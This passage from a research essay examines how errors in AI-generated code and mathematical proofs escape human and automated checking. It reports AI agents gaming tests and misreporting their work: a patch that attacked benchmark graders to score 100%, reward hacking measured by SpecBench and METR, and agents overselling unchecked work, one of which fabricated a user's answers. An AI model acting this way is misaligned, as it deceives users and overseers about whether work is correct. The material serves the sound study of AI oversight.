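The second test sensibly checks one of the special cases in the task, but the defective program passes it. Only a test with a refund can fail. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest a charge with an equal refund. A smaller refund would also produce a wrong total, but the tester would have to work out the right total to notice. When the refund equals the charge, anyone can see that the member should owe nothing.

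### Silent and visible defects in the same experiment

The experiment had 36 participants who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, had a silent defect on another and had a visible defect on the third. The order varied between participants. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

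Participants had to get their code past a set of automatic checks before handing in a task. Code with a visible defect failed, with a comment explaining the problem, while code with a silent defect passed. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results and missed the other 43 (61%). In 34 of those misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In both rounds, average confidence was only slightly lower for misses than for successes.

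| Task | Silent defect | What exposes it | Participants who fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | Two classes that share a boundary | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops a member from any second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading in the log, not the latest | Readings that are out of order | 4 of 12 |
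| Build a queue from a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag in two styles | 6 of 12 |
| Add up a member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge with an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Participants did best on the billing task, perhaps because it mentions refunds, which suggests a test. Almost everyone missed the defect caused by a single extra character, a `<=` where the code needed `<`. Results varied so much between tasks that the overall figure of 39% describes only these six defects, not silent defects in general.

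Beginners also fixed fewer silent defects (17%) than intermediate (39%) or advanced programmers (57%), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues say that participants readily identified the visible defects, but give no resolution rate for those defects. Such a rate would be hard to interpret, because participants could not hand in their code until the checks passed.

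Even without that number, the experiment helps separate the effect of a failed check from the effect of working on code. The same people wrote the same kind of Python function with the same agent in a single session. They knew they had a problem when a check failed, but when the checks passed, they approved wrong code in most cases and usually felt sure about it. Working on code did not protect them unless something drew their attention to the error.

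The comparison is imperfect because the visible defects were also cruder. In the billing task, for example, the code with the visible defect returned an empty result, which a participant might well have noticed even if no check had failed. A stricter experiment would give every participant the same defect and vary only whether a check exposed it.

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed what participants did in each of the 71 cases, using their messages to the agent, the code they ran and session recordings.

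| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after testing a relevant risk | 26 |
| Fixed it another way | 2 |

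Few of the misses were due to laziness. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the task required, but many of them reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Neither would necessarily expose the missing refunds. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example never tested whether upper and lower case mattered, tested it, and found that the code failed.

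The five participants who had the evidence and overlooked it show that a wrong result isn't always obvious. A crash is hard to misread, but a total of 50 looks like any other total unless the tester has already worked out that it should be 0.

An employer would find it hard to tell from the outside who was overseeing the agent well, because eye movements, heart rate and the amount of typing were not reliable guides. Participants who caught a silent defect took longer on the task, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, and spent more of that time not typing. They may have been reading or thinking, though this can't be confirmed from the logs.

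After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. In the second round, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but they chose more relevant checks and understood the results better. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement, as one participant reported thinking that the questions might contain a trap. Programmers normally get no such feedback on silent defects.

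### How long a scare lasts

In interviews before the experiment, people described visible failures as a jolt. One person had caught an AI citing an article that did not exist and resolved to check more carefully. If that effect lasted, visible failures would also help people catch hidden ones.

The experiment suggests that any such effect is short-lived. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came straight after a visible one, but in 1 of 11 cases (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive because the second group had only six participants.

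Participants who had not yet encountered a visible defect in the same round fixed roughly 40% of silent defects. If the effect of encountering a visible defect had simply worn off, the second group should have returned to about that level, but its rate fell to 9%. Perhaps correct work makes people less careful, or perhaps the six participants in that group were weaker or had harder tasks. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but six people are too few to rule out chance differences between individuals.

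### Wrong patches that a benchmark accepted

The defects in this experiment were artificial. Researchers have studied SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects, to see how often an AI's wrong solution to a real problem passes the tests. An AI tool receives the report and the project as it was at the time, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark counts the problem as solved if the patch passes the tests for that problem.

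In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined accepted patches from three tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human experts had selected for quality. The benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the problem themselves. When Wang and colleagues ran all of the projects' existing tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

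Some wrong patches might pass even the full set of tests. To find them, the researchers built PatchDiff. It gives a language model the AI tool's patch, the developers' patch and the relevant parts of the project, and prompts it to write a test that one patch passes and the other fails. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

Two patches can behave differently and both be acceptable, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these cases by hand. They judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From these results they estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, which would inflate the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

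One example comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. With automatic simplification switched off, it rejected ordinary points too, because its check for imaginary numbers did not work properly in that mode. The developers repaired the check, but the AI tool's patch skipped it in that mode. Ordinary points worked again, so the benchmark accepted the patch, but SymPy would now wrongly accept imaginary points as well. PatchDiff exposed the error by trying to create one.

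The 11% estimate relies on the 77 cases being typical and leaves out errors for which PatchDiff found no test. The tools it describes are now well out of date, but the gaps are in the benchmark's tests, so a newer model's incorrect patch can also pass because of them.

### Graders that are too strict and graders that are too lenient

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the solution. For example, one test loads a function by a name that isn't in the description, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails.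 Another 18.8% had tests for features that nobody had requested.

When a test is too strict, a capable model keeps failing it, and the model's developers want to know why. A test that is too lenient raises the score, which gives nobody a reason to investigate. OpenAI chose the 138 problems in its audit because models often failed them, so the audit was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong patches.

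OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. This audit did look for lenient tests. According to NeuronFeed's summary, human reviewers flagged tests with too little coverage in 9.4% of tasks, while a team of AI agents flagged them in 4.1%. If the human reviewers were right, the agents missed more than half of the tasks with weak tests.

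A more systematic way to find lenient graders is to feed them work that is almost right. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, a paper mainly about generating graders automatically, first checked the official ones. For SWE-bench Verified, they submitted three patches for each task:

- the developers' own patch, which the grader should accept
- an empty patch, which it should reject
- the developers' patch with one added line removed, which it should normally reject as well

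Even a crude grader rejects the empty patch. The patch with a missing line is more revealing because it resembles a competent programmer's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues checked unexpected verdicts by hand, since a program may work without a particular line. If the grader had accepted a patch that was wrong, they counted this as a defect in the grader. They also applied this method to a benchmark of customer service tasks, removing the last action that changed the database from an agent's run. A grader that reads only the conversation could wrongly accept the altered run, because the agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without having done so.

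Zhang and colleagues also report that such defects have been hard to remove. Ninety-three developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and 500 of those tasks became SWE-bench Verified. A year later, researchers found that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

### When the tests become the target

The errors discussed so far were either honest mistakes or planted. An AI that learns from test results, or keeps revising its code until the tests pass, may also find a way to pass them without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. Passing the tests is then weaker evidence that the code is correct, even though the code passes more often.

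In the most extreme case, a patch can attack the grader. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a third benchmark. The graders ran their tests in an environment that the patch could alter, then based the score on whatever the tests reported. A score can also mislead when the code is correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks from the projects' records of past changes. Those patches may have been correct, but they didn't show that the models could solve the problems.

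Reward hacking can look like ordinary bugs. The benchmark SpecBench measures the gap between an agent's pass rate on tests available while it works and its pass rate on tests held back until the end. An agent that passes 95% of the available tests and 70% of the others has a gap of 25 percentage points. SpecBench found that most of the gap came from code that mishandled unusual inputs or combinations of features, and less from deliberate exploits. An agent that stops as soon as the available tests pass will leave many such errors without intending to deceive.

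The gap grows with program size. For every tenfold increase in lines of code, the 90th percentile of the gap, the level only the worst tenth of results exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points. The typical gap may grow by less. One likely reason for the growth is that features can interact in pairs, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. If the tests mostly check one feature at a time, they cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong as the program grows.

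Longer tasks show a similar pattern. The research organisation METR reviewed successful runs on the longest tasks in its test suite, which would take a person more than eight hours, and judged at least 16% of those runs illegitimate. Newer models tend to cheat less on a given benchmark, but METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. People also give newer models larger tasks, so reward hacking may not become rarer in practice even if it declines on a fixed set of tasks.

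### Agents that claim more than they checked

A programmer who doesn't read the code or run the tests herself has to rely on the agent's report, which can hide an error even when a test has exposed it.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the Docent team at the AI research lab Transluce, estimates how often such reports go beyond the evidence. The team followed up on the suggestion in Redwood Research's essay that agents try to appear successful, and examined about 8,600 real coding sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and Transluce's own work. An agent oversells if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the session record supports.

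| Source of sessions | Sessions judged | Overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

A session counts toward the higher figure if it contains even one misleading claim, including a claim about something minor or one that the agent later corrected, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of the sessions ended with broken code. A misleading claim may also turn out to be true. In one session, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The link may well have been there. The team did not consider this case severe because the user would have noticed at a glance if the link was missing.

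In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a project. Its tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions came back with empty answers. The agent invented an answer to each one and saved the results as the user's decisions, in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user found out only because they could not remember answering any questions.

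These figures depend heavily on an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, which read each session and applied detailed criteria that another Claude model had helped draft. The team revised the criteria after checking samples by hand. It concentrated on the severe cases and had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict before deciding whether to keep it, so the 1.8% is better tested than the 34.7%. The breakdown by model shows that at least 95% of the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude models, so the judge was mostly assessing models from its own family and may miss some of the same errors they do.

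The judge could err in either direction. Reasonable people might disagree about what would mislead a user, as with the menu link. The team also found omissions hard to detect, such as when an agent calls its work ready without mentioning that it skipped a review. The judge had only the session record, not the finished project, so it could not always determine whether a claim was false.

The sixfold difference between the two collections is hard to explain because the judge used the same criteria for both, but the users, tasks and models differed. A single rate for coding agents in general would mean little. But the count doesn't depend on a user noticing the problem and complaining, which is an advantage over the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues collected from coding sessions.

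### Is matching code to its purpose a fuzzy task?

The planted defects all had a clear right answer. For example, anyone who understood the task would agree that a member with a full refund owes nothing. Much real software is less clear-cut, and some people who work on AI safety argue that deciding whether it does what its owner intended is itself a fuzzy task.

Every problem in a programming competition comes with an automatic checker, but ordinary programming work usually doesn't. A specification never lists everything the owner takes for granted. Developers discover many requirements only while building the program, when they run into odd data or a case nobody had thought of. Other requirements conflict. Making a program more secure may make it slower, and no rule determines how much speed the owner should give up, so two competent engineers can read the same code and disagree about whether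 it is good enough.

The difficulties with SWE-bench support this argument. Its problems require only small changes to well-documented projects, and three experts independently reviewed each one before it entered the Verified set. But when OpenAI audited 138 problems that looked suspicious, it found serious faults in about 82 of them. The share of faulty problems in the full set may be much lower, because OpenAI didn't choose the 138 at random. Still, if experts struggle to write a fair test for a single repair, they will probably find it harder to write one for a whole application.

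The argument matters most for code used in experiments, although Bowkis and colleagues classify writing such code as a crisp task. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare several training methods, and the agent's scoring code has a bug that favours one of them. Tests that check whether data moves correctly between steps will pass, and the code will run and produce a chart that looks fine, but the conclusion will be wrong.

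Programmers can catch more of these errors over time by writing better tests and learning from what happens when people use the program. A good deal of evidence supports this. Wang and colleagues exposed many wrong patches by running tests that the projects already had, and PatchDiff found more with the help of a small, cheap model. Once somebody has noticed that refunds matter and written a test for them, that test will from then on fail every time an agent makes the same mistake. In this way, part of a fuzzy task can become crisp. Readers who discover a weakness in a strategy or an essay have no equally simple way to expose the same weakness in the next one.

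But the reply works only for errors that somebody notices. If the billing program ignores refunds, it charges members too much, and some of them will complain. The defect in the waiting list, however, can put a member behind someone who applied later, and a member who can't see the queue has no way of knowing. Members would also have little reason to report a billing error that made the totals too low.

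Researchers have a similar bias. They look for a bug when an experiment gives a disappointing result, and they may find one, but they are more likely to accept a result they hoped for, even when a bug produced it. Repeated checking then removes errors that make results look worse but leaves those that make them look better.

Giving an agent more attempts doesn't necessarily help either. In SpecBench, letting agents search longer generally did not reduce the gap between their scores on the tests they could use and on the tests held back. An agent can correct its code only where it gets a signal that something is wrong, and retrying the same tests provides no new signal. A new test, a second implementation to compare against or an affected user can provide one. When scoring code produces a welcome result, finding an error may require someone to read the code closely or repeat the experiment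 independently.

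## When does a convincing mathematical argument hide an error?

Most mathematics is written in prose, whether by a person or a model. A proof sketch is an argument in ordinary language that leaves some steps to the reader. An error in a sketch can go unnoticed until someone works through the reasoning. Even a proof that Lean accepts may prove a different statement from the one intended.

### A right answer, a missing step and a wrong theorem

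A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, but the right answer is 1/3. An examiner with only an answer key would approve the first calculation. Whole proofs can also reach a true theorem by faulty reasoning, which does harm later when someone applies the same reasoning to another problem.

A sketch can also fail through what it leaves out. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is a short "proof":

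> The expected number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes grows as the even number grows. Routine estimates show that the true count stays close enough to the expected count that it never reaches zero. Computers have checked the small cases.

The first and last sentences are fine. The middle one relies on estimates that the sketch doesn't contain, and finding them is the whole difficulty. Mathematicians tried for more than two centuries without success. A critic can't point to the faulty line because the sketch leaves out the step where it would appear.

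In Lean, the proof can be flawless while the theorem is the wrong one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of a standard result about continuous functions. On a nonempty compact set, such as an interval that includes its endpoints, a continuous function attains a maximum. Someone who puts two phrases in the wrong order might translate it like this:

```lean
theorem has_max (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) :
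    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
```

The real theorem is that a single point x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. In the version above, each y may have its own x, so the proof can take x = y and use f(y) ≤ f(y), without needing continuity or compactness. Lean correctly accepts this proof, but a reader who trusts the name `has_max` will think Lean has checked a substantial theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* warns that such trivial mistranslations are especially likely in practice because they remain provable, and that other people may then cite them as deep results.

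### How long experts can miss an error

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that region aside, coloured the rest, and put it back. If its neighbours used only three colours, the fourth was free.

If a region's four neighbours used all four colours, Kempe freed one by swapping. He started from the red neighbour and exchanged red and green throughout the chain of red and green regions connected to it. The neighbour turned green, and red became available. This swap frees no colour if the chain also reaches the green neighbour, but then the chain separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so a blue–yellow swap works instead.

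When a region had five neighbours, Kempe's argument sometimes needed two colour swaps. Each swap is valid on its own, but in 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which carrying out one makes the other invalid.

Kempe's proof had stood for eleven years. Peter Guthrie Tait's independent proof of 1880 also lasted eleven years before Julius Petersen challenged it, so for a decade mathematicians had two faulty proofs of the same theorem. The theorem is true: Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer's help in 1976, and Georges Gonthier completed a formally checked proof in 2005. Nobody could therefore have exposed Kempe's error by finding a map that needed a fifth colour, and someone had to test his method on an awkward case instead.

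Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, found errors in his own work that led him towards formal proof. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on a paper he had written in 1993, while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. During these lectures Voevodsky discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated, but he found a weaker one that was sufficient. Several groups had already studied the paper in seminars and built on it without noticing the error.

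Another of Voevodsky's errors, in a paper with Mikhail Kapranov, lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the paper's main theorem was false, but he did not identify the mistake in the proof, and Voevodsky remained sure he was right until 2013. Voevodsky later observed that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author, find it hard to follow and recognise its style from correct arguments. Language models can produce hard, familiar-looking arguments at almost any length, and people may trust these arguments because of the developer's earlier successes.

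### Confident proofs from AI models

Models were producing convincing mathematical arguments that contained errors by 2025. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025), human experts graded models' written proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The first six models tested all averaged below 5% of the available points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, added soon afterwards, scored about 25%. Even so, the models consistently presented the problems as solved. When two models graded the proofs, they awarded up to 20 times as many points as the human graders did.

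Those scores are now out of date. By July 2025, an OpenAI model had earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. In 2026, AI companies began announcing proofs of problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades, and the errors that remain are in proofs that far fewer people can read.

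*First Proof* (2026) was an attempt to test models on ten questions from a group of mathematicians' own research. The group had answered the questions but not yet put the answers online, and posted them in encrypted form. The Sociable reports that in the group's own trials, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confident proofs for all ten questions, and two of the proofs held up under expert review.

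OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that six of the solutions (to problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company later counted at least five as probably right and accepted that one submission it had been confident about was wrong. The shorter list lacks problem 2. (The Sociable has the count rising from five to six, which is hard to square with a submission that OpenAI first trusted and then gave up.)

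OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (20 February 2026) that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review. The mistaken approval came to light within about a week, but conditions were unusually good because the people who set each problem already knew a proof and other specialists were keen to examine the attempts. An error in an ordinary technical lemma would attract much less attention.

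The first round had no official grading. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a more formal test of four systems, in which two or three mathematicians refereed the proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used these proofs to test AI checkers, leaving out one of the four systems because its proofs contained so many errors. It also added a separate check that each proof addressed the assigned problem, since a model can prove a slightly different theorem in English, as in Lean.

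AI graders have improved since 2025, though mostly in favourable conditions. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared AI grades with experts' grades for 435 model-written solutions to competition problems. Its best grader was off by an average of just under one point on a seven-point scale. But that grader had a reference solution and a marking scheme, which don't exist for a theorem that has just been proved for the first time.

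### What can change on the way into Lean

Translating mathematics into Lean used to require a specialist, but models now do much of it. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models get the statement wrong. AI systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. Lean checked whether each translation compiled, meaning that it was grammatical and its parts fitted together. AI judges then decided whether it had the same meaning as the original, and further reviewers examined many of the translations the judges rejected.

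| System | Compiled | Also accepted by the AI judges | Rejected | Rejections confirmed as translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 | Not reviewed |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting tool | 198 | 131 | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 29 | 3 |

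Human reviewers confirmed the 54 errors in the third row, and AI reviewers produced the other counts. Seeing Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 a great deal but also led to many more translations that compiled with the wrong meaning. The judges accepted 82.9% of translations from repair sessions of one or two steps but only 11.5% from sessions of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements presumably take more steps, so the repairs may not explain the whole drop.

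One of the confirmed errors was in a Lean translation of a textbook statement that a set of square matrices closed under multiplication and inverses must contain the identity matrix. When a matrix has no inverse, Lean's library uses the zero matrix as its inverse by convention. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but lacks the identity, so the translated statement is false, although the textbook meant something true. Three human reviewers gave this translation scores of 10, 5 and 2, so even people looking for such errors can miss them.

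The newer models did far better, with four confirmed errors between them. They probably made more, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, and the AI reviewers had missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues tested them against human verdicts. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen the statements during training.

As translations improve, a judge's warnings also become less useful. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct. If 1% are bad, only 8% of the rejections are correct. A reader would then have to investigate about twelve warnings to find one mistake, and might reasonably give up first.

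If a theorem is stated correctly in Lean and Lean accepts the formal proof, the theorem is true, but the English argument behind it may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the wrong one gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result could conclude that the original argument was sound.

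*FaithformBench* (2026) calls it "silent correction" when a translator turns an invalid step into a true formal statement. *LeanSide* (2026) measured how often its own system, which translates students' proofs into Lean, changed the meaning of a step. Experts found it had done so in 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The rate was about eleven times as high for the incorrect steps, which most needed checking. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match, and the translation could not compile until the system fixed the mistake. The system made these changes despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning, including mistakes.

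The same problem has affected a famous result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The company published a long paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found differences. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different argument to reach a different bound on the effect of pressure.

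Bastounis and colleagues do not allege that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem may therefore be correct, but mathematicians trying to learn from the paper are reading an argument that no program has checked.

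Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than determining whether any program will stop. Their result rules out a translator that never fails, but it doesn't show how often one will fail on the papers mathematicians actually write. The small error counts for the newest models suggest that ordinary statements are much easier than the worst cases.

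A company can also claim more in an announcement than Lean has checked. In October OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, describes a five-physicist committee's assessment of the main result as mostly a check that the Lean version agrees with the written claims. Woit objects that OpenAI called part of the work a completion of the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles, although the construction has no Higgs field. Woit is a harsh critic and was writing soon after the release, but if he is right, a perfect match between the paper and the Lean code would not have revealed the problem.

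### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results whose proofs OpenAI had helped to formalise in Lean, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, but described them as raw research data and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

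According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most of the results came from one fixed procedure, which used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time per result. Two of the most prominent results were produced differently. One is about the Riemann zeta function, and people edited its write-up. The other is a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects.

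OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, claims and assumptions, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

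Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it, while Infobae credits outside experts. If outsiders found it, the withdrawals show an oversight failure surfacing within a day. If OpenAI did, the overseer corrected its own mistake, and we learn little about how soon anyone else would have noticed.

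Outside reviewers have examined only part of the release. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a number theorist and leading user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven interesting, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin".

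An unreadable paper may be correct, but few people will do the work to find out. If they ask another model instead, someone still has to check its answer. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, its response labeled at least one prominent result a serious hallucination.

Three withdrawals out of 722 isn't an error rate, because nobody has checked all the rest. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. These matter because a model that rarely writes a convincing false proof can still produce an unreliable collection if it attempts enough problems that are too hard for it. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. As a made-up example, suppose it truly failed on about 3,600 of them but wrote a convincing false proof for 1% of those. The release would then include about 36 false proofs. If Lean had kept such errors out of the formalised results,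 all 36 would be among the roughly 216 main results without a Lean proof, or about one in six.

### Demanding the missing step

Even when a proof is only an informal sketch, a reader can ask for the missing step. Someone who doubts the "proof" of Goldbach's conjecture can ask which estimates the writer means, without having to find a counterexample. If the writer produces them, she can examine them and keep asking about anything unclear until nobody disputes any of the remaining steps. If the writer can't produce them, mathematicians will regard the conjecture as unproved, even though it may well be true.

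This custom puts the burden on the person making the claim and narrows disagreements. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a very long proof of the abc conjecture, a deep claim about adding whole numbers. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix named a single step that they believed was unjustified. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him, and a journal published the proof in 2021. The two sides did not reach agreement, but other specialists knew exactly which step to check, and many of them declined to accept the theorem while that step was in dispute.

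But someone has to make the demand, and for years Voevodsky's readers did not. Models also put the reader at a greater disadvantage, because a model can answer each question in minutes with ten more pages that may take the reader days to check. A reader who knows Lean can protect herself by writing a formal statement of the doubtful step and asking for a proof of it. The statement may be only a few lines long, and she doesn't have to read the proof because Lean checks it.

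Ethical advice is much harder to test by questioning. Suppose again that a woman asks whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes, and the adviser replies that his safety should come first. If she asks why, the adviser might answer that a serious fall would also take away his independence. Another competent adviser could accept that and still put his wishes first without making any identifiable mistake. The first adviser will eventually run out of reasons, but this isn't a flaw in the way a missing step is a flaw in a proof, because nobody expected the advice to follow from premises that everyone shares. The woman can still insist on evidence for the factual parts, such as how likely her father is to fall at home, but she has no comparable way to check how much weight the adviser gave to his wishes.

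## Can open-ended work be made to fail more loudly?

Several methods give people who judge advice, strategy or writing some of the outside signals that programmers get from running code. They expose different errors, at different speeds and costs, and an invented case makes them easier to compare. A company sells appointment software to hair salons and asks an AI model whether to expand into a neighbouring country. The model recommends entering next spring, and its report contains four kinds of statement:

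- Facts: the country has 40,000 salons, and the largest competitor charges €50 a month.
- A prediction: the company will have 2,000 paying salons there by the end of next year.
- A comparison: entering will earn more than spending the same money on the product at home.
- A goal: growing abroad is worth the extra strain on a small staff.

A manager reads the report and approves it. Any of the four could be wrong.

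### Easier review without a new signal

The company could start by making such reports easier to review. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a version of this idea in three studies of a computer-using agent, published in February 2026. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

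The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a checklist of what a right answer required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between summaries, so this comparison is rough. Several people who approved a wrong answer said the process had looked reasonable.

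For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and linked each item to the agent's record and screenshots. Every participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
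| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when approving a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy improved by two judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that both involved correct answers that participants had rejected with the old display. Participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so they still missed 46% of the errors, but those who missed errors felt more confident with the new one. With 12 participants, the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain.

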